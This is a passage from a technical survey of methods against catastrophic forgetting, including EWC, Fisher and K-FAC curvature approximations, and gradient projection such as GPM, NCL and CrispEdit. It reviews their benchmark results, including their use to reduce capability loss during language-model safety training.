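Wiest's most careful test used ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, split into ten tasks of 20 classes. Wiest trained a pretrained image model on the tasks with LoRA, using ten different class orders, and chose λ on separate validation data. Final accuracy was 66.2% with IEWC and 64.2% with the empirical Fisher, a difference of 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). The model Fisher with one sampled label scored 64.8%, not clearly different from the empirical Fisher. Every Fisher variant did best on validation data with the largest λ Wiest tried, so stronger penalties might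 have raised the scores and changed the gap. Training on all tasks together reached 82.0%.

Under the same protocol, IEWC showed no gain in a language model. Qwen2.5-3B learned three tasks in turn (stance detection in Chinese, science questions and arithmetic), and IEWC scored 0.11 points lower than the empirical Fisher, with an interval for the difference from −1.48 to 1.27. This was a poor test of the repair because both penalties scored about the same as training with no penalty, at 57%.

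A broader set of experiments covered five domains, but here Wiest chose the settings using the same scores that the table reports, which tends to flatter every method:

| Domain | No penalty | EWC (empirical Fisher) | EWC-DR | IEWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, accuracy | 29.0% | 59.8% | 56.9% | 63.3% |
| Language tasks, score | 57.6% | 59.7% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Image segmentation, overlap with the correct regions | 9.2% | 9.5% | 30.8% | 46.8% |
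| Time-series forecasting, squared error | 0.273 | 0.239 | – | 0.242 |
| Image generation, squared error | 0.068 | 0.030 | – | 0.030 |

IEWC's advantage was large in segmentation, where ordinary EWC had almost no effect, and moderate in classification. In the other three domains, IEWC was no better than EWC. A variant that gives extra weight to examples with unusual gradients raised the language score to 62.7%, but it scored slightly below EWC on the held-out test, where one of the three language tasks was different.

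IEWC improved on EWC most clearly when the training labels were noisy. With correct labels on a set of small photographs, EWC reached 56.2% and IEWC 59.8%. When Wiest flipped a quarter of the training labels, EWC fell to 27.7%, EWC-DR to 46.0% and IEWC only to 53.2%. This fits the explanation that badly fitted examples dominate the empirical Fisher.

### How many examples an estimate needs

Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, split the variance of an estimated Fisher value into a part from the choice of inputs and a part from sampling labels. Both parts are inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so halving the typical error takes four times as many inputs. Drawing more labels per input reduces only the second part, and computing the exact average over labels removes it.

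Sampling labels can add severe noise when the model is confident. At a confidence of 0.99, a sampled label gives the single-logit classifier a weight of 0.0001 in 99 draws out of 100 and 0.98 in the other. The average is the correct 0.0099, but nearly all of it comes from the rare draw. With 64 such examples, there is a 53% chance that the rare draw never happens, and the estimate then equals the empirical Fisher. Reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 9,700 examples. If all the inputs were alike, one example would be enough when averaging over the labels exactly instead of sampling them.

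This helps to explain van de Ven's finding that 500 images with exact labels did nearly as well as the full training set, which had at least 10,000 images per task. He recommends using fewer examples before switching to a cruder estimator. Wiest used 128 images per task on ImageNet-R and 64 examples per language task, so the sampled Fisher may have been noisy in those comparisons. Scholz and colleagues used sets of 10,000 and 75,000 examples with observed labels. Sets that large make the estimate more stable, but the contributions from confident predictions still shrink.

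## Small-network experiments and curvature beyond the diagonal

The diagonal Fisher omits interactions between weights, even when its values are exact. Researchers first tested EWC and gradient projection on small networks, mostly image classifiers, and later used networks of that size to compare the diagonal with fuller descriptions of curvature.

### The founding tests

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on permuted MNIST, where each task applies its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of handwritten digits. They trained a fully connected network on three shuffles in turn. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight mostly protected the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, it learned each new task and retained the old ones, and its error grew only modestly on longer sequences. The results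 are plotted as curves, without numerical scores, but a replication with the same title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found much less forgetting with EWC, although the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

The second test used sets of ten Atari games. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, for a maximum total of 10. With plain training, the total stayed below 1. Agents trained with EWC learned several games but scored lower than ten separate networks did. These agents also had substantial help beyond EWC, since the network kept a few weights specific to each game, a separate module identified the current game, and training returned to the same games several times.

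Farajtabar and colleagues compared OGD with EWC and A-GEM on three sequences of five digit tasks. These are the averages of the final accuracies on the five tasks:

| Method | Shuffled pixels | Rotations from 0° to 40° | Two digits per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.6% | 83.4% | 94.3% |
| EWC | 80.6% | 83.5% | 94.8% |
| A-GEM | 89.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| OGD | 88.4% | 88.3% | 98.8% |
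| All tasks together | 91.1% | 93.1% | 99.1% |

OGD was clearly best only when each task had its own pair of digits. It also used far more memory than A-GEM. Both stored 200 items, but each A-GEM item is a 784-pixel image, while each OGD item is a gradient with about 89,000 entries.

EWC barely improved on plain training here, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Saha and colleagues. On ten shuffles, they measured 90.0% for EWC, 83.6% for A-GEM and 82.6% for OGD. Both studies used the same network size, batch size and number of passes through the data, so the reversal is more likely due to tuning than to any property of the methods. Either ranking is therefore little evidence of how penalties and projection compare in general.

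Besides the shuffles, where GPM reached 93.9%, Saha and colleagues ran their method on three harder image benchmarks:

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | miniImageNet, 20 tasks | Five unrelated datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 68.8% | 52.0% | 88.6% |
| A-GEM | 64.0% | 57.2% | 84.0% |
| Replay | 71.7% | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| GPM | 72.5% | 60.4% | 91.2% |
| All tasks together | 79.6% | 69.5% | 91.5% |

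GPM had no measurable forgetting on CIFAR-100 or miniImageNet, yet it finished 7 and 9 points below joint training, so the whole shortfall must come from learning each task less well. HAT, which learns a mask over the network's units for each task, came within a point of GPM on all three benchmarks.

### What these tests leave out

Permuted MNIST is a convenient case for both tools, because two random shuffles of the same pixels have little in common. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017) reports that the important first-layer weights for different shuffles were uncorrelated, since the input images are uncorrelated. Using the Fisher matrix, Kirkpatrick and colleagues similarly found that when they shuffled nearly the whole image, the early layers used largely separate weights for each task, which suits a diagonal penalty. Tasks that shuffled only a small square in the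 middle of the image relied on similar weights throughout the network.

Projection is harder when the old and new inputs overlap. Suppose a linear model must keep its output for the input (1, 1) and raise its output for (1, 0.9) by 1. Only weight changes that are multiples of (1, −1) keep the old output unchanged, and each unit of that direction raises the new output by just 0.1, so the weights have to move by (10, −10). Plain training would need a change about 19 times shorter. The larger change is harmless in a linear model, but in a deep network it can move the weights well outside the region where the stored directions are still correct, and a cut-off that blocks nearly all of the new gradient may prevent any learning.

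Very different tasks also cause problems. Farajtabar and colleagues found that every method they tested failed badly when they rotated the digits by more than 90 degrees. Near 180 degrees, this may be partly because the tasks really do conflict, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6.

GPM's three harder tests also gave the network the identity of each task, and each task had its own output layer. When the network had to choose among the classes of all tasks, a replay-based method beat GPM, and Saha and colleagues think some replay is inevitable in that setting. The networks were also small and learned a sequence of tasks with clear boundaries. The test images covered everything the networks were meant to remember, whereas a retain set for a language model samples only a little of what the model can do.

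### One quadratic, two uses

Both tools can use the same estimate of the damage,

½ΔᵀCΔ,

where C is a curvature matrix computed from the retained examples. The section on null spaces used the letter C for the second-moment matrix of a layer's inputs. That is one such matrix: for a linear layer with a single output and the squared loss, it is exactly the Hessian.

Let cᵢ be the eigenvalues of C and aᵢ the components of Δ along the corresponding eigenvectors. The estimate becomes ½Σcᵢaᵢ². A penalty adds λ times this estimate to the new loss. Projection requires aᵢ = 0 wherever cᵢ exceeds a cut-off and does not penalize movement in the other directions.

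If the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 0.0001 and the new loss has a curvature of 1 along each eigenvector, then under a penalty with λ = 10 the weights move 2%, 9% and 99.9% of the way to the new optimum along the three directions. Under projection with a cut-off of 0.01, they move 0%, 0% and 100% of the way. As λ grows without limit, the penalty blocks movement along every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, leaving only the exact null space.

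A method therefore has to choose which matrix to use for C and, separately, whether to penalise movement along its steep directions or forbid it. EWC penalises this movement and uses a diagonal C, whose eigenvectors are single weights, while GPM forbids it and builds C from layer inputs. Because the two methods differ in both choices, a benchmark on which GPM beats EWC doesn't show which choice made the difference.

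A penalty also depends on the total distance from θ₀, so later steps can undo damage from earlier ones. Projection constrains each step separately and never pulls the weights back toward θ₀.

### Cheaper stand-ins for the full matrix

For a single layer with 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full C has about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ entries. The diagonal is the simplest substitute, but other approximations also need far less memory and compute than the full matrix.

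A rank-1 Fisher matrix has the form ccᵀ, where c is a vector with one entry per weight, so it needs no more memory than the diagonal. The penalty is (λ/2)(cᵀΔ)². In the two-weight example, c is (1, 1) and ccᵀ is the full Fisher matrix, so the penalty leads to the correct answer, (3, −1), which the diagonal misses. However, a rank-1 matrix protects only one direction. It works when the gradients of the retained examples all point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions, but otherwise leaves most of the behaviour unprotected.

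K-FAC keeps many more directions by exploiting the form of a layer's gradient, δxᵀ, with x the input and δ the output gradient. The Fisher entry for a pair of weights is therefore an average of the form δᵢxⱼδₖxₗ. K-FAC replaces this with a product of two averages,

(average of δᵢδₖ) · (average of xⱼxₗ).

It then needs only the matrix A, the average of xxᵀ, and the matrix S, the average of δδᵀ. Their Kronecker product, A ⊗ S, approximates the layer's curvature and contains every product of an entry of A with an entry of S.

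K-FAC assumes that weights in different layers do not interact and that, within a layer, the size and direction of the inputs are unrelated to those of the output gradients. The second assumption can fail. Suppose a layer has one output, half the inputs are (1, 0) with output gradient δ = 1, and the other half are (0, 1) with δ = 0. The true Fisher matrix has ½ and 0 on its diagonal, because the second weight has no effect on the predictions, but K-FAC gives ¼ for both weights. The diagonal Fisher is exact here, so K-FAC is not always better, even though it records interactions that the diagonal drops.

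The eigenvalues of A ⊗ S are the products of the eigenvalues of A and S. With eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.0001 for the inputs, and 2 and 0.001 for the output gradients, the layer has six directions:

| | Input eigenvalue 4 | Input eigenvalue 1 | Input eigenvalue 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output eigenvalue 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Output eigenvalue 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |

A projector based only on the inputs, with a cut-off of 0.01, frees the two directions in the last column. K-FAC, with the same cut-off on the products, also frees the other two directions in the bottom row. The retained inputs are large there, but changing that output has little effect on the rest of the network.

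### Natural Continual Learning

Kao, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural continual learning*, use C twice, once as a penalty and once to shape each step. Their method, NCL, starts from the penalised loss L_new + ½ΔᵀCΔ, whose gradient is g + CΔ. It then asks for the step δθ that lowers this loss the most while keeping ½δθᵀCδθ below a fixed limit. The best step points along −C⁻¹(g + CΔ), which gives the update

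θ ← θ − η[C⁻¹g + (θ − θ₀)].

Multiplying g by C⁻¹ divides its component along each eigenvector of C by the corresponding eigenvalue. This acts as a soft projection, shrinking the components along steep directions and enlarging those along flat ones. The term Δ = θ − θ₀ pulls the weights back towards their old values. Training stops where g + CΔ = 0, as it would under the ordinary penalty.

In the two-weight example, C is the all-ones matrix, which has no inverse. A weak prior on the weights would add 0.01 to its diagonal, making it invertible with eigenvalues 2.01 and 0.01. The first NCL step with η = 0.01 then moves the weights from (1, 1) to about (2.005, 0.005). This raises the new output from 1 to about 2.005 but the old output only from 2 to about 2.01. Under the ordinary penalty, the first step would raise both outputs by the same amount. NCL ends at about (2.96, −0.94), close to the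 ideal (3, −1).

Kao and colleagues argue that neither the penalty nor the projection is enough alone. With a penalty and plain gradient descent, the network can temporarily forget the old task on the way to a good solution, as Hess and colleagues also observed with replay. If the new loss has several minima, training can even settle in one where the old task is permanently forgotten, even with an exact C. A soft projection without the pull towards θ₀ still takes small steps in directions that harm the old task, so long enough training ends at a minimum of the new loss alone.

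NCL was tested with K-FAC matrices on Split MNIST, which divides images of digits into five tasks, and Split CIFAR-100, which divides small photographs into ten. In the easiest of the three settings, the network is told which task it is performing. In the "shared outputs" setting, it is not told, and all tasks use the same output units. In the hardest setting, it must choose among the classes of every task. OWM is an earlier projection method based on layer inputs.

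| Method | Digits: task known | Digits: shared outputs | Digits: all classes | Photos: task known | Photos: shared outputs | Photos: all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 81.6% | 59.5% | 19.9% | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| Diagonal penalty | 98.7% | 63.4% | 20.1% | 75.4% | 20.0% | 7.7% |
| K-FAC penalty | 99.0% | 67.9% | 20.0% | 76.6% | 26.6% | 7.6% |
| OWM | 99.4% | 87.5% | 80.7% | 77.1% | 28.5% | 29.2% |
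| NCL | 99.6% | 91.5% | 69.3% | 78.4% | 38.8% | 26.4% |
| All tasks together | 99.7% | 98.7% | 98.3% | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

When the network knows the task, every method does well. When it must choose among all the classes, both penalties are no better than training without a penalty, even though Kao and colleagues searched λ over 18 orders of magnitude. K-FAC improves on the diagonal in the first two settings, but switching from a penalty to NCL helps more when the outputs are shared. In the hardest setting, OWM beats NCL, which is also sensitive to its prior there and scored 47.5% on the digits with a default value.

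A further experiment by Kao and colleagues isolates the effect of the optimiser. They trained recurrent networks on six short stimulus-and-response tasks, comparing NCL with a K-FAC penalty trained by Adam. Both methods used the same objective and the same approximation to C. At λ = 1, the penalty failed catastrophically and NCL did not, but raising λ to between 100 and 1,000 made the penalty perform as well as the projection methods.

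Their explanation is that a large λ makes Adam's divisor resemble C, so Adam acts like a soft projection. To test this, they used a large λ only when computing the divisor and kept λ = 1 in the gradient. This also made the penalty effective. This mechanism would help explain why EWC so often needs a much larger λ than the Bayesian derivation suggests.

### The projector in CrispEdit

Ikram and colleagues' method, CrispEdit, uses K-FAC to block updates in high-curvature directions instead of penalising them. Let U_in and U_out hold the eigenvectors of A and S. Projecting each layer's gradient matrix Q takes three steps.

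1. Rotate the gradient into the eigenvectors' coordinates by computing U_outᵀQU_in. The entry in row i and column j is now the gradient's component along a direction whose curvature is the ith eigenvalue of S times the jth eigenvalue of A.
2. Set every entry whose curvature exceeds the cut-off to zero.
3. Rotate back by multiplying by U_out on the left and U_inᵀ on the right.

The user chooses a share γ, and the method blocks the smallest set of directions that accounts for at least that share of the total curvature. A projector based on inputs alone is the special case in which the second step zeroes whole columns.

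CrispEdit never builds the full projection matrix, which for the large layer above would be as big as C itself. It stores the two sets of eigenvectors and the mask instead, which come to about 281 million numbers, compared with 59 million for a diagonal Fisher. The rotations needed to project one gradient take roughly as much arithmetic as running that layer forward on 37,000 tokens. But A and S need to be computed only once for the original model. For a series of edits, Ikram and colleagues update running averages with the matrices from each batch, so they can discard the old edits.

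One weak point in the procedure is that CrispEdit projects the gradient before passing it to Adam. Adam's rescaling can then put part of the step back into the blocked directions, as in the experiments by Chavan and colleagues.

### A base model that has not converged

CrispEdit does not need θ₀ to be a minimum of the retained loss, because Ikram and colleagues measure the damage with a Bregman divergence. For one example with loss ℓ, old output f₀ and new output f, it is

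ℓ(f) − ℓ(f₀) − ∇ℓ(f₀)ᵀ(f − f₀).

This is the change in the loss minus the part that is linear in the outputs. Its value and slope are both zero at θ₀, even if the model is poorly trained. To second order it equals ½ΔᵀGΔ, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, the average of JᵀH_out J. J is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights, and H_out is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs.

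For the squared loss, the divergence is ½(f − f₀)², which does not depend on the label. For cross-entropy, it is the KL divergence from the old predictions to the new ones, and G is the model Fisher. The KL derivation of EWC's penalty gives the same quantity.

However, the subtraction changes what the constraint measures. Suppose the old output is 2.5 and the target is 2. Raising the output by 0.1 increases the squared loss by 0.055, but the divergence is only 0.005, so a tolerance set on the divergence does not set the same tolerance on the loss. The constraint preserves the old model's outputs, and the retained loss stays close to its old value only if those outputs barely move.

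### Why the input null space is smaller

Ikram and colleagues also prove that, for any one layer, the null space of the retained inputs lies inside the null space of G. Suppose ΔWx = 0 for every retained input x. The layer's outputs, and therefore the network's, do not change, so JΔ = 0 for every example. This makes ΔᵀGΔ zero, because it is an average of terms (JΔ)ᵀH_out(JΔ). Since G is positive semidefinite, GΔ must also be zero.

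The reverse does not hold, because if later layers ignore one of the layer's outputs, changing the weights that produce it gives ΔWx ≠ 0 without affecting any prediction. A curvature constraint therefore leaves at least as many directions free for learning as null-space projection does, and often more.

The null space of G leaves more room for updates but gives a weaker guarantee. Keeping ΔWx = 0 in every layer fixes the retained outputs for steps of any size, whereas steps in the null space of G preserve them reliably only near θ₀. In the earlier model with output θ₁θ₂, that null space contains the direction (1, −1), and moving along it reduced the output from 1 to −3. The proof also covers only exact null spaces. With approximate ones, which method leaves more room depends on the cut-offs.

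### Five projectors on a small network

To see how much the approximations lose, Ikram and colleagues used LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They trained it to 99% accuracy on MNIST and then fine-tuned it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with projected gradient descent. Each run used one of five matrices to define the blocked directions:

- the exact Hessian of the MNIST loss
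- the Gauss–Newton matrix
- K-FAC
- EK-FAC, which keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but estimates the curvature along each one afresh
- the second-moment matrix of the layer inputs, as in Adam-NSCL.

They varied γ from about 0.2 to 0.9999999 and recomputed the projector whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%. This produced a curve of MNIST accuracy against Fashion-MNIST accuracy for each matrix.

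The exact Hessian gave a good trade-off, and the Gauss–Newton matrix came close to it. K-FAC and EK-FAC followed the Gauss–Newton curve reasonably well, while the input matrix did clearly worse. Since all five runs excluded steep directions in the same way, this comparison isolates the choice of C, unlike the comparison of GPM with EWC.

The experiment covers only one pair of tasks on one small network, and regular recomputation kept the projector accurate as the weights changed. Ikram and colleagues did not include a diagonal matrix, so the experiment does not measure how much K-FAC improves on EWC's approximation. They take the result as support for using K-FAC where the exact Hessian is impractical to compute, including in the language models that a later section covers.

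### The diagonal against Kronecker factors

Chen and Garner (2024), in *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared EWC's diagonal penalty with a K-FAC penalty. They used LoRA to fine-tune two OPT language models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They penalized the change LoRA makes to the original weights, so the usual EWC and K-FAC formulas still applied. They estimated the matrix for each penalty from 20,000 samples of the models' pre-training text and measured forgetting on another 2,000.

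They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The table gives it for two of their six fine-tuning tasks: MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Penalty | 350M, MNLI | 350M, WikiText-103 | 1.3B, MNLI | 1.3B, WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
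| Before fine-tuning | 15.4 | 15.4 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| None | 523.7 | 31.7 | 23.6 | 24.3 |
| Equal for every weight | 33.7 | 20.6 | 15.7 | 15.9 |
| Diagonal | 18.7 | 16.9 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| K-FAC | 17.2 | 16.1 | 11.5 | 11.6 |

The diagonal Fisher prevented most of the damage. For the larger model on WikiText-103, it prevented 83% of the rise in perplexity, while K-FAC prevented 97%. K-FAC's lead was generally smaller on the larger model, and on one task, QNLI, the diagonal did slightly better.

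These figures depend on λ, which Chen and Garner varied in steps of ten and chose by weighing new learning against forgetting. On MNLI with the smaller model, a stronger diagonal penalty brought perplexity down to 16.9, below anything K-FAC reached, but accuracy on the new task fell to 82.0%, compared with 84.2% for the K-FAC setting in the table. K-FAC thus offers a better trade-off between the two goals, but the diagonal penalty can retain as much if the developer accepts less learning.

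K-FAC also needs more data. The diagonal did as well with 20 samples as with 20,000, but with 20 samples K-FAC's perplexity on MNLI with the smaller model rose to 21.4, worse than the diagonal's 18.6. With 200 samples, K-FAC again did better than the diagonal.

The gap was much wider in speech synthesis. Chen and Garner adapted StyleTTS 2, a model that imitates a speaker from a short recording, to one woman with an Indian accent. They used a speaker-recognition model to measure how closely the synthetic speech matched her real voice and those of nine other speakers with different accents.

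| Model | Similarity to the new speaker | Similarity to the nine others |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.216 | 0.293 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.654 | 0.203 |
| LoRA with diagonal penalty | 0.633 | 0.224 |
| LoRA with K-FAC penalty | 0.648 | 0.280 |

The diagonal approximation recovered about a quarter of what the model had lost on the other speakers, and K-FAC recovered 86%. With a λ ten times larger, the diagonal approximation reached 0.270 on the other speakers, but similarity to the new speaker fell to 0.575.

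## Trials in safety training

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. It is a natural use for a retain constraint because it trains on narrow data a model whose broad abilities are worth keeping. The loss of general ability that can follow is called the alignment tax. Sun and colleagues define it as a model's score on general benchmarks before safety training minus its score afterwards. Their safety training lowered the IFEval score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 64.3% to 51.9%, a tax of 12.4 points on that benchmark.

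The cause of the tax cannot be identified from its size. Projection addresses only interference, where safety updates move the weights along directions that other abilities depend on. Sun and colleagues list other possible causes, including the choice of training data, a badly specified objective, poorly calibrated refusals, optimiser settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks themselves. A model that has learned to refuse too readily will score lower on a knowledge test even if its knowledge is intact, much as Shi and colleagues' models scored lower because their answers had become terse.

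### Protecting two directions

Sun and colleagues call their projection method Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA). In their main experiments, they represent general ability with two reference gradients, each averaged over 200 examples. One uses examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions with responses, and the other uses examples from HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones.

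The OGPSA trials used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 examples from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the models to reproduce refusals written by GPT-4o-mini, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained them to make refusals more likely relative to unsafe answers. OGPSA recomputed the reference gradients every 30 steps in SFT, which took about 234 steps, and every 5 steps in DPO, which took about 78.

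The table gives scores after SFT followed by DPO. The first four benchmarks measure how well the model resists harmful requests, and the other six measure general ability.

| Benchmark | Qwen, original | Qwen, plain | Qwen, OGPSA | Llama, original | Llama, plain | Llama, OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 65.5% | 92.5% | 90.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| WildChat | 16.0% | 65.8% | 63.6% | 15.8% | 59.4% | 45.8% |
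| Stereotype | 96.7% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 89.9% | 72.6% | 88.1% |
| StrongReject | 44.8% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 56.6% | 99.9% | 94.5% |
| SimpleQA | 3.33% | 0.53% | 3.03% | 1.90% | 0.28% | 3.28% |
| GPQA | 34.2% | 31.0% | 31.3% | 22.9% | 26.9% | 28.0% |
| MMLU | 73.5% | 72.1% | 70.6% | 71.1% | 69.0% | 70.0% |
| IFEval | 64.3% | 51.9% | 64.0% | 67.3% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| HHH | 88.8% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 86.6% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
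| AdvGLUE | 77.6% | 66.9% | 72.4% | 46.3% | 34.5% | 43.7% |

Sun and colleagues summarise these scores as an average gain, which rises from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen. To compute it, they divide each benchmark's change by the original score and average the ten results. This gives great weight to benchmarks with low original scores. For SimpleQA, the relative changes are

plain: (0.53 − 3.33)/3.33 = −84.1%,

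OGPSA: (3.03 − 3.33)/3.33 = −9.0%.

The 75.1-point difference on SimpleQA adds 7.5 points to the ten-benchmark average, out of a total improvement of 8.8 points, although the model answered only 25 more questions per thousand correctly. IFEval improved by 12 percentage points but accounts for only 1.9 points of the improvement. Without SimpleQA, the average gain would be 47.1% for plain training and 48.5% for OGPSA.

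With OGPSA, the average gain on Llama rises from 19.74% to 32.98%, but only because of SimpleQA. Over the other nine benchmarks, the average gain falls from 31.4% to 28.6%, mainly because the model refused fewer toxic requests on WildChat, which also has a low original score.

On IFEval, OGPSA recovered nearly all of Qwen's loss and 60% of Llama's. On AdvGLUE, it recovered at least half of the loss for both models. Qwen's safety scores hardly changed, so weaker safety training is unlikely to explain its recovery. That explanation is harder to rule out for Llama, whose safety scores on WildChat and StrongReject fell.

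Differences of two or three points mean little in these results, because Sun and colleagues report no error bars and give two HHH scores, 89.97% and 87.07%, for what appears to be the same SFT configuration. They left out the harmless requests in XSTest, so their safety tests contain only harmful ones and do not directly measure whether the trained models refuse too much.

### Comparisons and cost

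Sun and colleagues also tried three simpler remedies: averaging the weights of the original and safety-trained models, LoRA, and replay with 10,000 UltraFeedback examples. After SFT and DPO on Qwen, averaging and replay both scored about 73% on StrongReject, compared with 97% for OGPSA. LoRA scored 100% on StrongReject but only 29% on IFEval.

These remedies might do better with tuning. Sun and colleagues tried only one replay mixture, and their LoRA learning rate was a hundred times the one they used for full fine-tuning. They also report no run of ordinary fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate, a comparison that Joshi and colleagues found important.

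The comparison of OGPSA with GPM, which protects layer inputs, covers only SFT on Qwen. The IFEval score was 57.3% with plain training, 61.9% with GPM and 63.0% with OGPSA. The difference between the two methods was larger on SimpleQA, where GPM scored 1.1% and OGPSA 3.6%.

Plain SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, OGPSA 2 hours 56 minutes and replay 4 hours 5 minutes. OGPSA took 61% longer than plain SFT, but its reference examples added only 11% more tokens, so most of the extra time was probably spent handling and projecting gradients with billions of entries.

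### What the reference examples protect

Sun and colleagues varied the reference data on Qwen, with SFT and DPO as separate runs:

| Reference gradients | SimpleQA after SFT | IFEval after SFT | SimpleQA after DPO | IFEval after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79% | 57.3% | 1.57% | 63.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 1.16% | 58.0% | 1.94% | 62.5% |
| HaluEval | 3.70% | 62.9% | 3.17% | 61.7% |
| Both, averaged into one | 3.49% | 63.4% | 3.28% | 61.0% |
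| Both, kept separate | 3.61% | 63.0% | 3.35% | 63.4% |
| GSM8K | 3.44% | 60.6% | – | – |

The paper concludes that the reference data should match the abilities a developer wants to keep, but its results support this only weakly. Although UltraFeedback consists of instructions, it restored little of the instruction-following ability lost after SFT, while HaluEval restored most of it. More surprisingly, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K restored factual recall almost as well as HaluEval did.

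Mathematics problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA asks about, so the projection may be protecting something more general, perhaps the model's tendency to answer short questions at all. Training only on refusals could suppress that tendency. If so, much of the drop in the SimpleQA score would come from the model refusing questions it should answer, though projection would still reduce the drop. Counting how many of the wrong answers were refusals would test this, but Sun and colleagues do not report that count.

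The number of reference examples mattered little. With 50 per direction instead of 200, the SimpleQA score after DPO was 3.37% instead of 3.35%. Refreshing the basis mattered more. In SFT, the score was between 3.56% and 3.68% when the basis was refreshed every 5, 15 or 30 steps, and 1.02% when it was never refreshed.

Refreshing more often also made the DPO model safer. The StrongReject score was 63.6% with plain DPO, 72.6% with a refresh every five steps and 80.6% with one every two. This is surprising because projection only removes parts of the safety gradient, so to first order it should slow safety training. However, that argument applies to the training loss, and StrongReject tests the model on harmful requests in disguised forms that the training data may not cover. Sun and colleagues do not explain the improvement.

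### Two directions among seven billion

It is not obvious why protecting two directions should matter in a model with seven billion weights. If the safety gradient pointed in a random direction, the expected share of its squared length inside a two-dimensional span would be

2 / 7,000,000,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Removing so little would change the gradient by about one part in 60,000, which is less than the rounding error of the 16-bit numbers commonly used to train language models. The projected run would therefore be almost the same as the plain one. The projection would have a real effect only if the safety gradient overlapped with the reference gradients far more than it would by chance.

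Projection can help even when the safety gradient overlaps only slightly with a single reference gradient. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Projection removes a fraction c² of the safety gradient's squared length, so if c is −0.1, the safety loss falls 1% more slowly, to first order. Without projection, the step would raise the reference loss at a tenth of the fastest possible rate. Projection prevents that rise, again to first order.

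An overlap of this size is plausible because both gradients come from the same model and may share directions that control the length or format of its replies. But Sun and colleagues do not measure the overlap, and they list diagnostics for gradient conflict as future work. Measuring it would add almost no computation, since OGPSA already computes the necessary inner products at every step. Projecting against two random directions would also be a useful control, because it should have no effect.

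The ablations provide indirect evidence of overlap. Refreshed gradients preserved SimpleQA performance and a fixed basis did not, so the result depends on which two directions the method protects. SimpleQA performance also recovered in Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, so chance is an unlikely explanation. These results do not show how large the overlap is or what behaviour it represents.

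### Layer inputs in reinforcement learning

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) protects many more directions by projecting each layer's gradient away from the inputs that general tasks use. Its method, NSPO, modifies GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to each prompt and a reward model scores them. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

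GRPO normally includes a KL penalty, but Niu and colleagues argue that in safety training it pulls the model back towards unsafe replies. They therefore omit it from NSPO and rely on projection. They compute the covariance projector from 1,000 examples of general questions, mathematics and code, and allow updates only in directions with eigenvalues below 5 × 10⁻⁴. They train on 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with rewards from Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier.

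The first three rows of the table give the percentage of harmful replies, so lower is better. In the other rows, higher is better.

| Benchmark | Llama3-8B, before | Llama3-8B, NSPO | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| ALERT | 3.8 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
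| AlpacaEval | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| GSM8K | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| MATH | 27.6 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

Harmful replies also became rarer on four other safety benchmarks, and scores on two more capability benchmarks changed by at most 1.2 points. The largest loss was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies to ordinary instructions with those of an older, weaker model.

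Other methods usually did well on only one of the two goals. On Qwen, W-DOOR matched NSPO on HarmBench but reduced the GSM8K score to 57.9%. BFPO, which trains on helpfulness data as well as safety data, preserved Qwen's capabilities, but the model still gave harmful replies to 11.3% of HarmBench prompts.

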